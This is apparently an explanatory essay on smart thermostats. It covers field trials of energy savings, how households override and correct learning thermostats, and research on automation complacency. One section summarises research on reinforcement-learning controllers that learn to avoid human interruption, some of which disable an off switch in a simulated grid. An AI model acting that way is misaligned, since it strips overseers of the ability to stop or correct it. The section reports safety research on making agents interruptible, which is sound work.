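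The two thermostats also differed in their defaults. The Nest came with Auto-Away on, and 88% of its users left it on. Lyric owners had to set up location detection themselves, and only half were using it by the end of the heating season. This fits the idea that automation saves more when people don't have to turn it on. However, the Lyric was also harder to install and schedule, so the pilot can't show how much of the difference in savings was due to the default.

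### A randomised trial of a thermostat that did not sense occupancy

One large randomised trial of a smart thermostat found no overall savings. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) studied 1,385 California households that volunteered in 2012 and early 2013 after being approached in places such as shopping malls and festivals. About half, chosen at random, were offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation, and the rest kept their existing thermostats.

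Installers succeeded in 73% of the homes that received the offer, 19% declined, and 8% had complications such as incompatible equipment. Leaving out the homes without an installation would have reintroduced selection bias, so the researchers compared all the homes that received the offer with all those that did not. They then divided the difference by the share of homes where installation succeeded. For example, if the offer cut average energy use by 0.73%, the effect in the homes that installed a thermostat would be 1%.

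Over 18 months, the estimated effect was a 0.09% decrease in electricity use and a 1.70% increase in gas use, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The engineering estimates that utilities use to justify subsidies were for savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. Those engineering estimates are much lower than the manufacturers' claims, partly because they are percentages of a household's total electricity or gas use.

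The evidence against the prediction is stronger for gas than for electricity. Based on the paper's standard errors, the plausible range for gas use is from a saving of about 2% to an increase of about 6%, which excludes the predicted 4% saving. For electricity, the range is from a saving of about 4% to an increase of about 4%, so the predicted 1.3% saving remains possible. The researchers write that their most detailed electricity estimates reject the prediction, but the standard errors look too large for that.

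This thermostat followed schedules of temperatures and times that its users had set, and it did not sense whether anyone was home. It learned how quickly the house warmed and cooled, and used this to time the changes between setpoints. It also compared users' settings with those of similar households, and let users switch to a lower-energy setting from their phones when they went out. The trial therefore mainly tested what happens when scheduling and overriding become easier. It provides little evidence about taking the decision away from people.

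Brandon and colleagues looked for an explanation in almost four million records from 372 of the thermostats, most of them in Northern California. Unlike many owners of older programmable thermostats, these households created schedules, usually on the day of installation. Their scheduled temperatures were reasonable, averaging about 64°F for heating and 79°F for cooling. But they overrode their schedules nearly 1.7 times a day, typically to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

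The researchers concluded that people's behaviour had undone the savings. They divided the households by how they used their thermostats. Those that scheduled more setpoints than the median household used 8% less gas than the control group, and the tenth that scheduled the most used 19% less. The tenth that most often overrode their schedules used about 32% more.

However, the households chose how often to override, so this part of the study is not a randomised comparison, and Brandon and colleagues caution against reading it as causal. A family with a draughty house or a new baby might override the schedule often and use a lot of gas with any thermostat. Households that overrode less than the median did not use significantly less gas than the control group either, which counts against the idea that overrides explain the missing savings. Overrides may well have contributed, but the trial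 doesn't show by how much.

The new thermostats saved electricity only on the 18 days when the utility asked its customers to conserve it. On those days, homes with the thermostats used about 4% less than they otherwise would have. The researchers found no such effect when the state's grid operator issued alerts, and they don't know why the results differed. Hour-by-hour estimates suggest that on the utility's alert days, the households cut back early and then increased their use before the peak period ended.

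### Automatic response to electricity prices

Automation has a clearer advantage when it is better to use energy at some times of day than at others. Few people want to adjust their air conditioning every time the price of electricity changes, since each adjustment saves only a few cents. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied an ecobee feature that makes these adjustments automatically. It can cool the house in advance while electricity is cheap, then raise the setpoint by one to four degrees when the price is high. Users choose how aggressive the feature should be on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 turns it off.

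The experiment ran in Ontario in the summer of 2019, among people who already had ecobee thermostats and paid prices that varied by time of day. The company encouraged a randomly chosen group to sign up for a package of features that included this one. The main analysis covered 2,133 thermostats, 1,319 of them in the encouraged group. Many people did not finish the setup, so the researchers used the random encouragement to estimate the effect on those who activated the feature.

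Those users' air conditioners ran for about 44 fewer minutes between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., a drop of 88%. The percentage is large partly because air conditioners in comparable homes ran for only about eight minutes an hour during that period. The saving was between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day.

Users seldom undid the change. In the earlier working paper of the same title, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2021) reported overrides during the expensive hours on about 5% of summer days. When people overrode the feature, they cancelled its change to the setpoint almost exactly. About 7% of enrolled households later moved the scale to its lowest setting, but most never changed their original choice.

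The gap between this figure and the 1.7 overrides a day in California doesn't show that people accept automatic changes more readily than their own schedules, because the two figures measure different things. Blonz and colleagues counted only summer weekdays on which someone turned the setpoint down between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., and they excluded days when the thermostat was already in hold at 10 a.m. Brandon and colleagues counted temporary changes in either direction at any hour, mostly in autumn and winter.

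All groups saved similar amounts, but only the third of households who were most often home had a measurable loss of comfort. Their homes were about half a degree Fahrenheit further from their preferred temperature during the day. Blonz and colleagues describe the outcome for the other two-thirds as a win-win, which seems fair. However, they counted discomfort only in hours when a sensor detected movement, so they would have missed the discomfort of someone napping in a warm bedroom.

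An earlier randomised trial also found large effects at peak times. *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology* (Harding and Lamarche, 2016) reported that households with smart thermostats and prices that varied by time of day cut their peak electricity use by up to 48% and moved a substantial amount of that use to cheaper hours. Shifting use can lower a bill and relieve the grid without reducing total energy use by nearly as much, so this finding doesn't contradict the California result.

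### Whether an override is an error

Brandon and colleagues describe households that depart from the efficient settings as not complying with the technology's intended use. That makes sense for checking an engineering prediction based on people leaving the settings alone. But it is a poor definition of a mistake, because someone who turns up the heat when they are cold is using the thermostat for its purpose.

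If an hour of extra heating costs 30 cents and the resident would gladly pay 50 cents to be warm, overriding the thermostat increases energy use but leaves the resident 20 cents better off. Counting the override as an error assumes that people should want to minimise their energy bills, which few do. There is still a case for discouraging some overrides, because burning gas harms other people through pollution and the resident may not pay for that harm. A more accurate thermostat would not resolve this conflict between the resident's interests and everyone else's.

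A better test is whether the resident would have wanted a different result if they had known what was happening and what it cost. By this test, heating an empty house is usually an error, and so is letting a sleeping resident get cold. Forgetting to cancel a hold before a holiday is also an error, although it is the resident's and the thermostat worked as instructed. Choosing 70°F on a cold evening and accepting the cost is not an error.

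Overrides can therefore mean different things. Some correct a thermostat that wrongly treated the house as empty, and some respond to a change of plans that no thermostat could have predicted. Others are for comfort, and a few are mistakes. Energy meter readings don't show which kind occurred. Even the direction of the change can mislead. In the California trial, a small number of households scheduled the heating to drop to about 55°F every morning, then overrode it when they got home, at a different time each day. Their overrides look like large increases in energy use, but they were part of an economical way to heat a house without a fixed schedule.

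The main California result is ambiguous in the same way, because Brandon and colleagues had no temperature readings from the homes that kept their old thermostats. They couldn't tell whether the new thermostats had made people more comfortable for the same amount of energy. If so, the new thermostats may have prevented some errors without saving energy. In the Oregon pilot, more than half of each group said their homes had become more comfortable, even though gas use fell in one group and rose in the other.

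Counting overrides also misses much of the energy wasted on empty homes, since nobody is there to turn the heating down.

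## How householders correct a learning thermostat and what it learns from them

Yang and Newman asked people why they turned the dial, which override counts and energy readings don't show. Between February and September 2012, they interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had the original Nest. In ten of the households, the person who mainly ran the thermostat also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed and how they reacted to the device. Yang and Newman compared the diaries with weekly screenshots of the schedule and the Energy History, which showed when the heating or cooling had run.

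The sample was small and unusual. Of the 19 main users, 18 were men, and many worked in software. The Nest cost $249, while an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. The study therefore can't show how common each problem was, but problems arose even among people who were skilled with technology and keen to try it.

Most participants liked the Nest, largely because of its display and phone app, but they disagreed about how well it learned. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and eight said the learning did not work well. Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures. People who often adjusted the temperature to suit the circumstances had more trouble.

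One man was content with his Nest in February but by August was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down. "Once you turn it down, then it learns that," he explained, and the cooler setting became part of the daily routine. Another participant had the opposite complaint and called the thermostat "arrogant" for moving away from a temperature they had chosen for the evening.

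### Disuse, reduced checking and workarounds

Human-factors researchers use the term "disuse" for switching off or ignoring automation that would have helped. One diarist was working at home when Auto-Away treated the house as empty and let it warm to about 80°F. He turned the setpoint down to 73°F and switched Auto-Away off. He then walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours, because he wasn't sure that switching it off had solved the problem. A week later he found that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out. He regretted switching Auto-Away off, but left it off because he expected it to make the same mistake again.

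His choice may have been reasonable if he minded a hot afternoon much more than a higher bill. But if the thermostat had waited longer before switching to away mode, it might have avoided doing so while he was home and still detected an all-day absence.

In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away was turned on but sometimes failed to start when people were out, which wasted energy. One owner discovered after two months that it had not worked for several days during the hottest week, and set up a fixed daytime schedule instead.

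Someone has to look at the records to discover that the thermostat didn't switch to away mode when the house was empty, and at first many participants did look. One saw that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day, raised the setpoint by one degree, and then saw it run for only six or seven. But participants paid less attention once they had settled on a schedule.

*Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) followed up 15 people from nine of the households, 12 to 21 months after they installed the Nest. Many could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule or the Energy History. Only two explicitly said they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy. One man, who said "I just have faith in it," had not checked for about a year.

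When participants looked at their records for these interviews, people in four of the nine households found that the thermostat was not working as they had believed:

- The man who had switched off Auto-Away was now using a manual Away setting when he left for the weekend. It cooled the empty house to 80°F, although his ordinary daytime setback was 85°F. He had never changed the Away temperature.
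- Another owner had checked his phone after leaving on a Friday and seen that the thermostat was in Away mode. It later came out of that mode and cooled the house while he and his wife were still away.
- A couple believed that their two thermostats were adjusting themselves to the family's needs. One of them had no schedule at all.

These people had some reason to trust the thermostat, since it kept them comfortable when they were home. But they couldn't tell from their comfort what it did while they were out. It is harder to say whether they were complacent, in the sense of checking the thermostat less than its reliability warranted. Researchers can compare people's checking with a known failure rate in laboratory experiments, but not in these interviews.

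Other participants kept the learning on and found workarounds. One deleted the many small changes the Nest had added to his schedule. Another erased a learned schedule that was "all over the map" and from then on made no more than three adjustments a day. A third programmed the schedule by hand because he thought his family chose extreme temperatures and didn't want the thermostat to learn from them.

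Residents who limit their adjustments to avoid teaching the thermostat a bad habit may have to put up with the wrong temperature. Workarounds could also have effects that the owners didn't understand. One man deleted the temporary changes from his schedule, found that the Nest had stopped learning, and assumed that it was his fault.

Another man noticed that Auto-Away had almost stopped switching on, and suspected that he had too often told the thermostat he was home. This would fit the Nest patent, in which correcting a setback promptly lengthens the wait before the next one. Months later, he concluded that the thermostat was in a poor place to detect movement. Both explanations are plausible, and he had no easy way to tell which was right.

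### An override is both a command and training data

When a resident lowers the setpoint to 72°F, they are telling the thermostat to cool the house now. A learning thermostat also uses the change as training data about what people in that house want at that time of day, though the resident may have intended it only as a command. The data do not include who turned the dial, why they did it or how long they wanted the change to last.

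The original Nest gave people no convenient way to mark which changes it should remember. One man set 75°F on a Wednesday and later found the same setting on the other four weekdays. A household that overrode its thermostat about 1.7 times a day, as households in the California trial did, would make about 12 of these unmarked changes a week.

A simple illustrative learner, which is not Nest's algorithm, shows how a temporary change can become permanent. Each time someone overrides the evening setpoint, the learner moves its schedule 30% of the way towards the temperature they chose:

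new setpoint = old setpoint + 0.3 × (override − old setpoint)

Suppose a family schedules 76°F for summer evenings, and a guest who prefers 72°F stays for three nights.

| Evening | Scheduled setpoint | What people do | Setpoint for the next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76°F | Turn it down to 72°F | 74.8°F |
| 2 | 74.8°F | Turn it down to 72°F | 73.96°F |
| 3 | 73.96°F | Turn it down to 72°F | 73.37°F |
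| 4, after the guest leaves | 73.37°F | Nothing | 73.37°F |

After the guest leaves, the schedule is still 2.6 degrees cooler than the one the family chose, so the air conditioner uses more energy. If nobody adjusts the thermostat, the learning algorithm counts the lack of a change as approval and keeps the new setting.

Undoing the change takes longer than making it. If the family overrides the schedule to 76°F every evening, the scheduled temperature rises to 74.16, 74.71, 75.10, 75.37 and then 75.56°F, so they need five evenings to get within half a degree of where they started. A family that overrides the schedule only when it is more than two degrees off would stop after the first correction, and the thermostat would have learned 74.16°F, which they tolerate, instead of the 76°F they prefer.

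Evenings without an override can do more harm if the thermostat's schedule becomes harder to change as they accumulate. Suppose the thermostat gives every evening equal weight and counts 20 evenings without an override as 20 choices of 73.37°F. Even if it ignores all earlier evenings, one override to 76°F would then raise the schedule by only about an eighth of a degree, compared with 0.79 degrees under the original rule.

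Learning more slowly would reduce the guest's influence. If the thermostat moved its schedule only 10% of the way toward each override, the three evenings would leave the schedule at 74.92°F. But a family whose preference had permanently changed to 72°F would then need 20 overrides to bring the schedule within half a degree of that temperature, compared with six under the original rule. No learning rate would let the thermostat distinguish a guest's visit from a lasting change in preference, because the first three evenings look the same in both cases.

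People who are very uncomfortable will usually adjust the thermostat, so a lack of corrections carries some information, but it is weak evidence about what they want. In a companion study of ordinary thermostats, Yang and colleagues describe a woman who forgot to turn her heating back up from 64°F to 70°F. She realised only after her husband had come home two days in a row and remarked on the cold. A learning thermostat would have treated the hours before he came home as evidence that she wanted 64°F.

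### Why some controllers learn to avoid interruption

The thermostat in the example copies overrides too readily. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives numerical rewards, may instead learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of carrying in boxes from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it receives nothing. The average reward for going outside is therefore only 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside. The person only wanted to keep it out of the rain, but the interruptions have in effect changed its task.

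Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. They show that this depends on a small detail of how it learns. Q-learning and SARSA are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Suppose the action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′. Both methods then move the old estimate part of the way towards a target, much as the illustrative thermostat moved its setpoint:

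- Q-learning: target = r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in s′)
- SARSA: target = r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken in s′)

The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a person interrupts the controller in s′, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action available there, while SARSA uses the value of the action the person made the controller take.

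An example from the paper's proof, with γ = 0.5, shows why this matters. The controller can take a cautious action that gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves it in the same situation, or a bold action that gives a reward of 1 and leads to a second situation. There it can get another reward of 1, unless a person forces it to take an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, always choosing the bold action is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, compared with 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for always choosing the cautious action.

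Suppose the person interrupts half the time, and the controller's current value estimates are 2 for its own best action in the second situation and 1 for the forced action. The targets for the bold action are then as follows.

| Method | Target without an interruption | Target with an interruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| SARSA | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

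Under SARSA, the bold action now has a lower value than the 1.8 for staying cautious, so the controller learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. It needs no concept of a person or an off switch, only to have learned that one situation yields less reward than another. Under Q-learning, the bold action still has a value of 2, so the controller keeps entering the situation where the person can stop it.

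SARSA is easy to fix. Orseau and Armstrong replace the forced action in its target with one drawn from the controller's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. The modified version is safely interruptible under the same assumptions as Q-learning:

- There is a finite number of situations, the controller can reach each one from any other, and rewards have upper and lower limits.
- It tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its random exploration fades and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.
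- Whether an interruption happens, and what the controller does during it, depends only on the current situation.
- The reward function correctly describes the task.

The controller needs to keep exploring, but if an interruption always succeeded in some situation, it might never learn what its other actions there were worth. The proof therefore allows some interruptions to fail during learning, with a success rate that approaches 100% only in the limit.

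One formula in the paper sets the success rate of a command to stop after t steps at 1 − c/log(t), where c is a positive constant no greater than 1. If c is 1, the command fails about 14% of the time after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. A smaller c makes failures rarer but does not eliminate them. The theorem therefore preserves the controller's long-run behaviour by allowing some overrides to fail, which would be hard to accept for an emergency stop.

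Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other ways of changing a controller's actions. They also tested several methods in a small simulated grid, where a supervisor could stop the agent from reaching its goal unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and a version of SARSA modified in the same way did not disable the switch. Ordinary SARSA did, as did an evolution strategy, a method that searches directly for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

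The evolution strategy's result matters because Orseau and Armstrong had left it unclear whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safe to interrupt. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the important factor is what a method is designed to maximize. If it maximizes the total reward actually received, avoiding interruptions can increase that reward.

The two methods that had left the off switch alone did worse in another test, where agents could drink whisky that made many of their later moves random. Agents trained with those methods drank it because they ignored its effect on their actions, just as they had ignored interruptions. Agents trained with the two methods that had disabled the switch avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get the right behaviour in both cases, but only by choosing which changes the controller treats as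 interruptions and which as part of its surroundings.

Neither response to interruption fully meets a household's needs. A thermostat might be rewarded only for saving energy, in a home where the residents cancel evening setbacks but sleep through those at night. With SARSA, it could learn to favour night setbacks because nobody cancels them. With Q-learning, it could continue to assign value to evening setbacks as if nobody would cancel them, so the residents would have to keep cancelling them indefinitely. Both problems arise because the reward leaves out comfort.

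Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so their controller has nothing to learn from an interruption. In a home, though, an override is often the best available evidence that the controller has misjudged what people want. A learning thermostat should therefore learn from some overrides, and it needs a way to tell which ones.

### Marking exceptions and explaining what the thermostat learns

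One of Yang and Newman's proposals is to let people mark a change as an exception, which the thermostat would obey but not learn from. In the illustrative example, the family could mark the guest's three evenings, and the schedule would stay at 76°F. This would be simple to build, but people don't always know at the time that a change is exceptional. They may find it easier to judge afterwards, though Yang and Newman were unsure when or how a thermostat should ask.

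In a British trial reported in *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) gave each of 30 households one of three experimental thermostats for about a month. Energy prices in the trial changed every half hour, and two of the thermostats learned what temperature people wanted at each price. All three had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour. Pressing it did not affect what the two learning thermostats learned.

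Participants used the button for exceptions such as unusually cold mornings, but some also pressed it because energy was cheap. The thermostat was supposed to learn regular preferences like wanting more heat when prices were low, but pressing the button kept this preference out of the data. A way of marking exceptions therefore works only if people understand what the thermostat is meant to learn.

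Yang and Newman's participants often didn't understand how the Nest learned from their adjustments. One wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it. Another complained that the instructions "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)." Few people wanted to study how the learning worked unless something had gone wrong, so the researchers suggested giving small explanations during ordinary use. For instance, when someone turned the dial, the display could show that the change would also affect tomorrow evening.

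Alan and colleagues offer some evidence that making the learning visible helps. In one of their two learning versions of the thermostat, each press of the temperature buttons updated the learning algorithm, and the display showed the new temperature it recommended. A user might have to press four times to move the setpoint by half a degree. The other version held the requested temperature for an hour before returning to what it had learned.

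Some participants believed that their thermostat was learning the times of day at which they wanted heat, although it considered only prices. This mistake was more common with the second version, and two computer science students made it. Participants with the first version, including an antiques dealer with no technical background, often described the learning more accurately. But the researchers interviewed only 26 households across all three designs and found no significant differences in how people used them. The trial gives modest support to the idea that visible learning improves understanding, but it doesn't show that better understanding leads to better control.

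### Suggesting a schedule instead of changing it

The system could also work out a better schedule and let the resident decide whether to use it. In their follow-up study, Yang and colleagues proposed that the system make suggestions people could accept immediately, and that it prompt them periodically to reconsider their schedules.

*How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes a test in Virginia in the summer of 2014 of ThermoCoach, a system that suggests thermostat schedules to residents. ThermoCoach used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to record for six weeks when people were home, then emailed each household three suggested schedules alongside its current one. The suggestions kept the household's usual temperatures but added setbacks at times when the home was often empty. Each came with an estimated saving of 5%, 7% or 10% and a warning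 about its likely effect on comfort. Residents could activate a schedule by clicking a button, edit it first or do nothing.

The trial compared three groups, all with Nest thermostats. One programmed the thermostat by hand, another used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, and the third programmed it by hand and also received the ThermoCoach email. All three received Nest's monthly energy report, so the report alone can't explain the differences between them.

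The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that programmed by hand, and 12.4% more than the group with Nest's automation. Pisharoty (2014) reports in *ThermoCoach*, her thesis on the same trial, that the ThermoCoach schedules cut energy costs by 5% relative to programmable thermostats, while the Nest's schedules raised them by 7%. People who kept control of their schedules therefore saved more energy than people who left them to the Nest.

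These figures warrant caution because the trial involved only 39 homes, about 13 in each group. In the Florida study of Nest thermostats, results varied so widely between homes that a few unusual households could account for a 5% difference between groups this small. The trial's participants were also highly educated and mostly keen to save energy, and the researchers sent only one set of suggestions, in a single summer.

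ThermoCoach also asked permission, unlike the Nest's Auto-Schedule, and based its schedules on when people were home rather than on how they had adjusted the temperature. It might have done better because it asked or because it had better information. A fourth group whose thermostats adopted the ThermoCoach schedules automatically would have helped to separate these explanations.

Eight of the 13 households that received suggestions adopted a new schedule. Of the 36 homes that completed the interviews, 15 had previously kept one temperature all day. All six of these that received suggestions added setbacks, while none of the other nine changed their schedules.

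The interviews suggest why an email could succeed where an interface had not. One man had grown up believing that a constant temperature was the most efficient, and he accepted the mildest suggestion as a low-risk way to test the idea. Residents could also supply facts that the sensors had missed. One woman thought a suggested setback of 87°F was far too high for her rabbits. Another rejected a warmer bedroom because she was having hot flashes. An automatic system might have learned these facts only after making the rabbits or the second woman uncomfortable.

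Huang, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Reef*, later explored a thermostat that would take comfort into account and suggest setpoints as well as schedules.

ThermoCoach's suggestions did not keep people attentive after they had chosen a schedule. One woman accepted a schedule with a setback of 83°F, which was higher than she had realised. Whenever she saw 83°F on the thermostat she turned it down, but it didn't occur to her to check the schedule. A learning thermostat might have learned from her repeated overrides, but ThermoCoach did not use them. She suggested that it send a follow-up email when someone keeps overriding a schedule they have accepted.

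Another household chose the most aggressive schedule, but an unexplained error kept the thermostat from ever switching to it. The residents found out only at the final interview, about two months after the email.

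## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

The interviews with Nest owners couldn't show whether people who went months without looking at their schedules were checking too rarely. In a laboratory, researchers decide when the automation fails and can count how many failures people catch.

Researchers now use "automation complacency" to mean that a person responsible for monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and, as a result, misses a problem or notices it late. Someone who checks diligently and still misses a faint signal isn't complacent. Older definitions describe a state of mind. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the research, cites one from a US programme that collects incident reports from pilots: "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance." Experimenters measure what people miss because self-satisfaction is hard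 to observe.

### Missed failures in simulators

The best-known experiments are in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

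For some participants, the automation caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. A large difference between the two groups appeared after about 20 minutes. People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied detected 82%.

When monitoring the engine was their only task, people detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They missed more when they also had two other tasks to do by hand.

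People seem to stop checking a system that behaves consistently, even if it is consistently mediocre. The 33% detection rate is an average across people whose routine was consistently good and people whose routine was consistently poor. If the two groups were the same size, neither can have detected more than 66% of the failures, which is still well below 82%.

The automation in these experiments failed repeatedly within a session, whereas real equipment may run for months between failures. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People who also had tracking and fuel-management tasks were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had manual control. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

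People who only had to monitor the engine did equally well early and late. But a third group, who did a simple and presumably duller watching task, also got worse with time. Attention can therefore lapse from tedium as well as from competing tasks.

Drivers may also fail to respond. De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system*, put 20 people in a simulated car that kept its own distance from the vehicle in front. When the system failed, only half of them took over the speed control, which they had to do to avoid coming within 10 centimetres of that vehicle.

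The experiment is good evidence that people may fail to act, but weaker evidence about why. Participants gave the emergency the highest risk rating of any condition, so some of the half who did nothing may have seen the danger and expected the car to recover, though the result is often taken to mean that they didn't notice.

### An experiment that found almost no complacency

An earlier study had looked for complacency and mostly failed to find it. In Thackray and Touchstone's *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), 40 students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. They had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, which meant constantly comparing numbers. Half the students had a computer aid that alerted them to such pairs. The aid missed two of the session's 24 pairs, one early and one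 near the end.

The aid missed two pairs for each of the 20 students using it, and they caught 35 of those 40. Students without the aid caught 36 of the same 40. But the aid slowed students down at its first failure, which they took 28 seconds to notice, compared with 14 seconds for the unaided group. By the end of the session the times were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap closed because the unaided group slowed down, probably from fatigue.

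The same experiment shows why a designer might accept some complacency: an aid can make people slower to notice its failures and still make them much faster overall. Students took an average of 6.6 seconds to respond to a pair the aid had flagged. Across all 24 pairs, including the two the aid missed, students with the aid averaged about 8 seconds per pair and those without it about 25.

Thackray and Touchstone suggest that the aided group stayed alert because the instructions said the computer would miss a few conflicts and that backing it up was an important part of the job. The two groups also reported similar levels of effort and attentiveness. Another likely reason is that the students had little else to attend to. Their only other monitoring job, spotting altitude readings that had turned into three Xs, was easy and used the same screen. The experiment could also have missed a moderate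 effect because each student faced only two failures.

### How attention moves to other tasks

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This explains most of the results so far. A tracking task needs constant correction, and its errors are visible at once. An automated engine monitor usually needs nothing, and each time people check it and find it working, another check seems less worthwhile. They therefore move their effort to the tasks that appear to need it.

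If the automation's reliability keeps changing, the monitor also seems to need attention, so people keep looking at it. If people have no other tasks, they have nothing else to work on. On this account, a complacent person may be working hard on another task.

Incident reports fit this explanation. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents in which people had lost track of the situation. They found that the main problem was a failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. They counted over-reliance on automation separately. Gawron gives the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami as an example of distraction. The crew were trying to work out whether a landing-gear light was faulty and didn't notice that the aircraft had begun to descend.

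A computer simulation offers some further support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a network of simple connected units that reproduced the basic complacency effect, along with the effects of task complexity, varying reliability and handing control back to the operator from time to time. People don't necessarily learn as the network does, but its behaviour shows that the pattern can arise without any feeling of self-satisfaction.

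Some people seem more prone to complacency. Gawron reports an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their reliance on everyday automation, such as cash machines. Those who scored high on complacency were worse at monitoring an automated system, but they were also worse at a manual tracking task. Complacency scores also had a correlation of about 0.7 with how often the students had everyday lapses of attention. The questionnaire may therefore partly measure how attentive people are in general.

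Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. This makes sense if the cause is competition for attention, since practising with automation that nearly always works gives people more evidence that they can safely look elsewhere.

### Automation bias

Complacency concerns how often people check automation, while automation bias concerns how they use the information it gives them. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and errors of commission, where someone follows advice that is wrong.

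Suppose a thermostat's app warns users whenever the heating runs in an empty house. A family on holiday who assume the heating is off because they have had no warning may be making an error of omission. Now suppose the app reports that the house is empty and recommends lowering the temperature. A parent who accepts, forgetting that the babysitter is there, makes an error of commission. Checking the app more often would not have helped, because the parent had already seen the message and needed to compare it with what they knew.

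The two problems overlap, because someone who relies on an alert usually also stops checking for themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Adding a second person to check a recommendation may therefore help less than it appears to.

### The dispute over the word

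Some researchers think "complacency" explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that has acquired a scientific name. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. They also say that these models can't be proved wrong and people apply them far beyond the situations they came from.

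Blaming an accident on complacency can be circular. An investigator might conclude that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, when the evidence for the complacency is that the pilot missed the warning. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker makes a similar complaint about Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness.

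*Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the researchers Moray and Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals." The designer may deserve more of the blame if the operator had three tasks and a display that barely changed when the automation failed.

Defenders of the concept reply that researchers can measure it separately from the outcome, by observing people's behaviour, taking physiological readings or asking them questions. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but only when someone has taken those measurements. An experimenter can record how often each person looked at a gauge before it failed, but accident investigators often have no such record, so the objection is much stronger against accident reports than against experiments.

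People who rarely check a reliable system may be right, because checking takes time they could spend on something else and most checks find nothing. Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how often they should have checked.

A household example illustrates such a standard. Suppose a thermostat develops a hidden fault about once every 100 days, such as no longer switching to away mode. The fault wastes $1 a day until someone checks the records and fixes it, and the owner would pay 50 cents to avoid the nuisance of each check. Checking more often shortens the faults but takes more effort.

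| Owner checks every | Cost of checking per day | Average waste per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50.0 cents | 0.5 cents | 50.5 cents |
| 10 days | 5.0 cents | 4.8 cents | 9.8 cents |
| 30 days | 1.7 cents | 13.6 cents | 15.3 cents |
| 100 days | 0.5 cents | 36.8 cents | 37.3 cents |

When faults are rare, there is a simple formula for the best interval. Let c be the cost of a check, r the average number of faults per day and w the daily waste from a fault. A fault that starts at a random time between two checks lasts for half the interval on average, so with T days between checks, the total daily cost is about c/T + r × w × T/2. It is lowest when

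T = √(2c / (r × w)).

In the example, the best interval is √(2 × 0.50 / (0.01 × 1)), or 10 days. By this standard, checking every day would waste effort and checking every 100 days would be complacent. If the thermostat were four times as reliable, the best interval would double to 20 days, so a sensible owner should check less often as a thermostat proves reliable.

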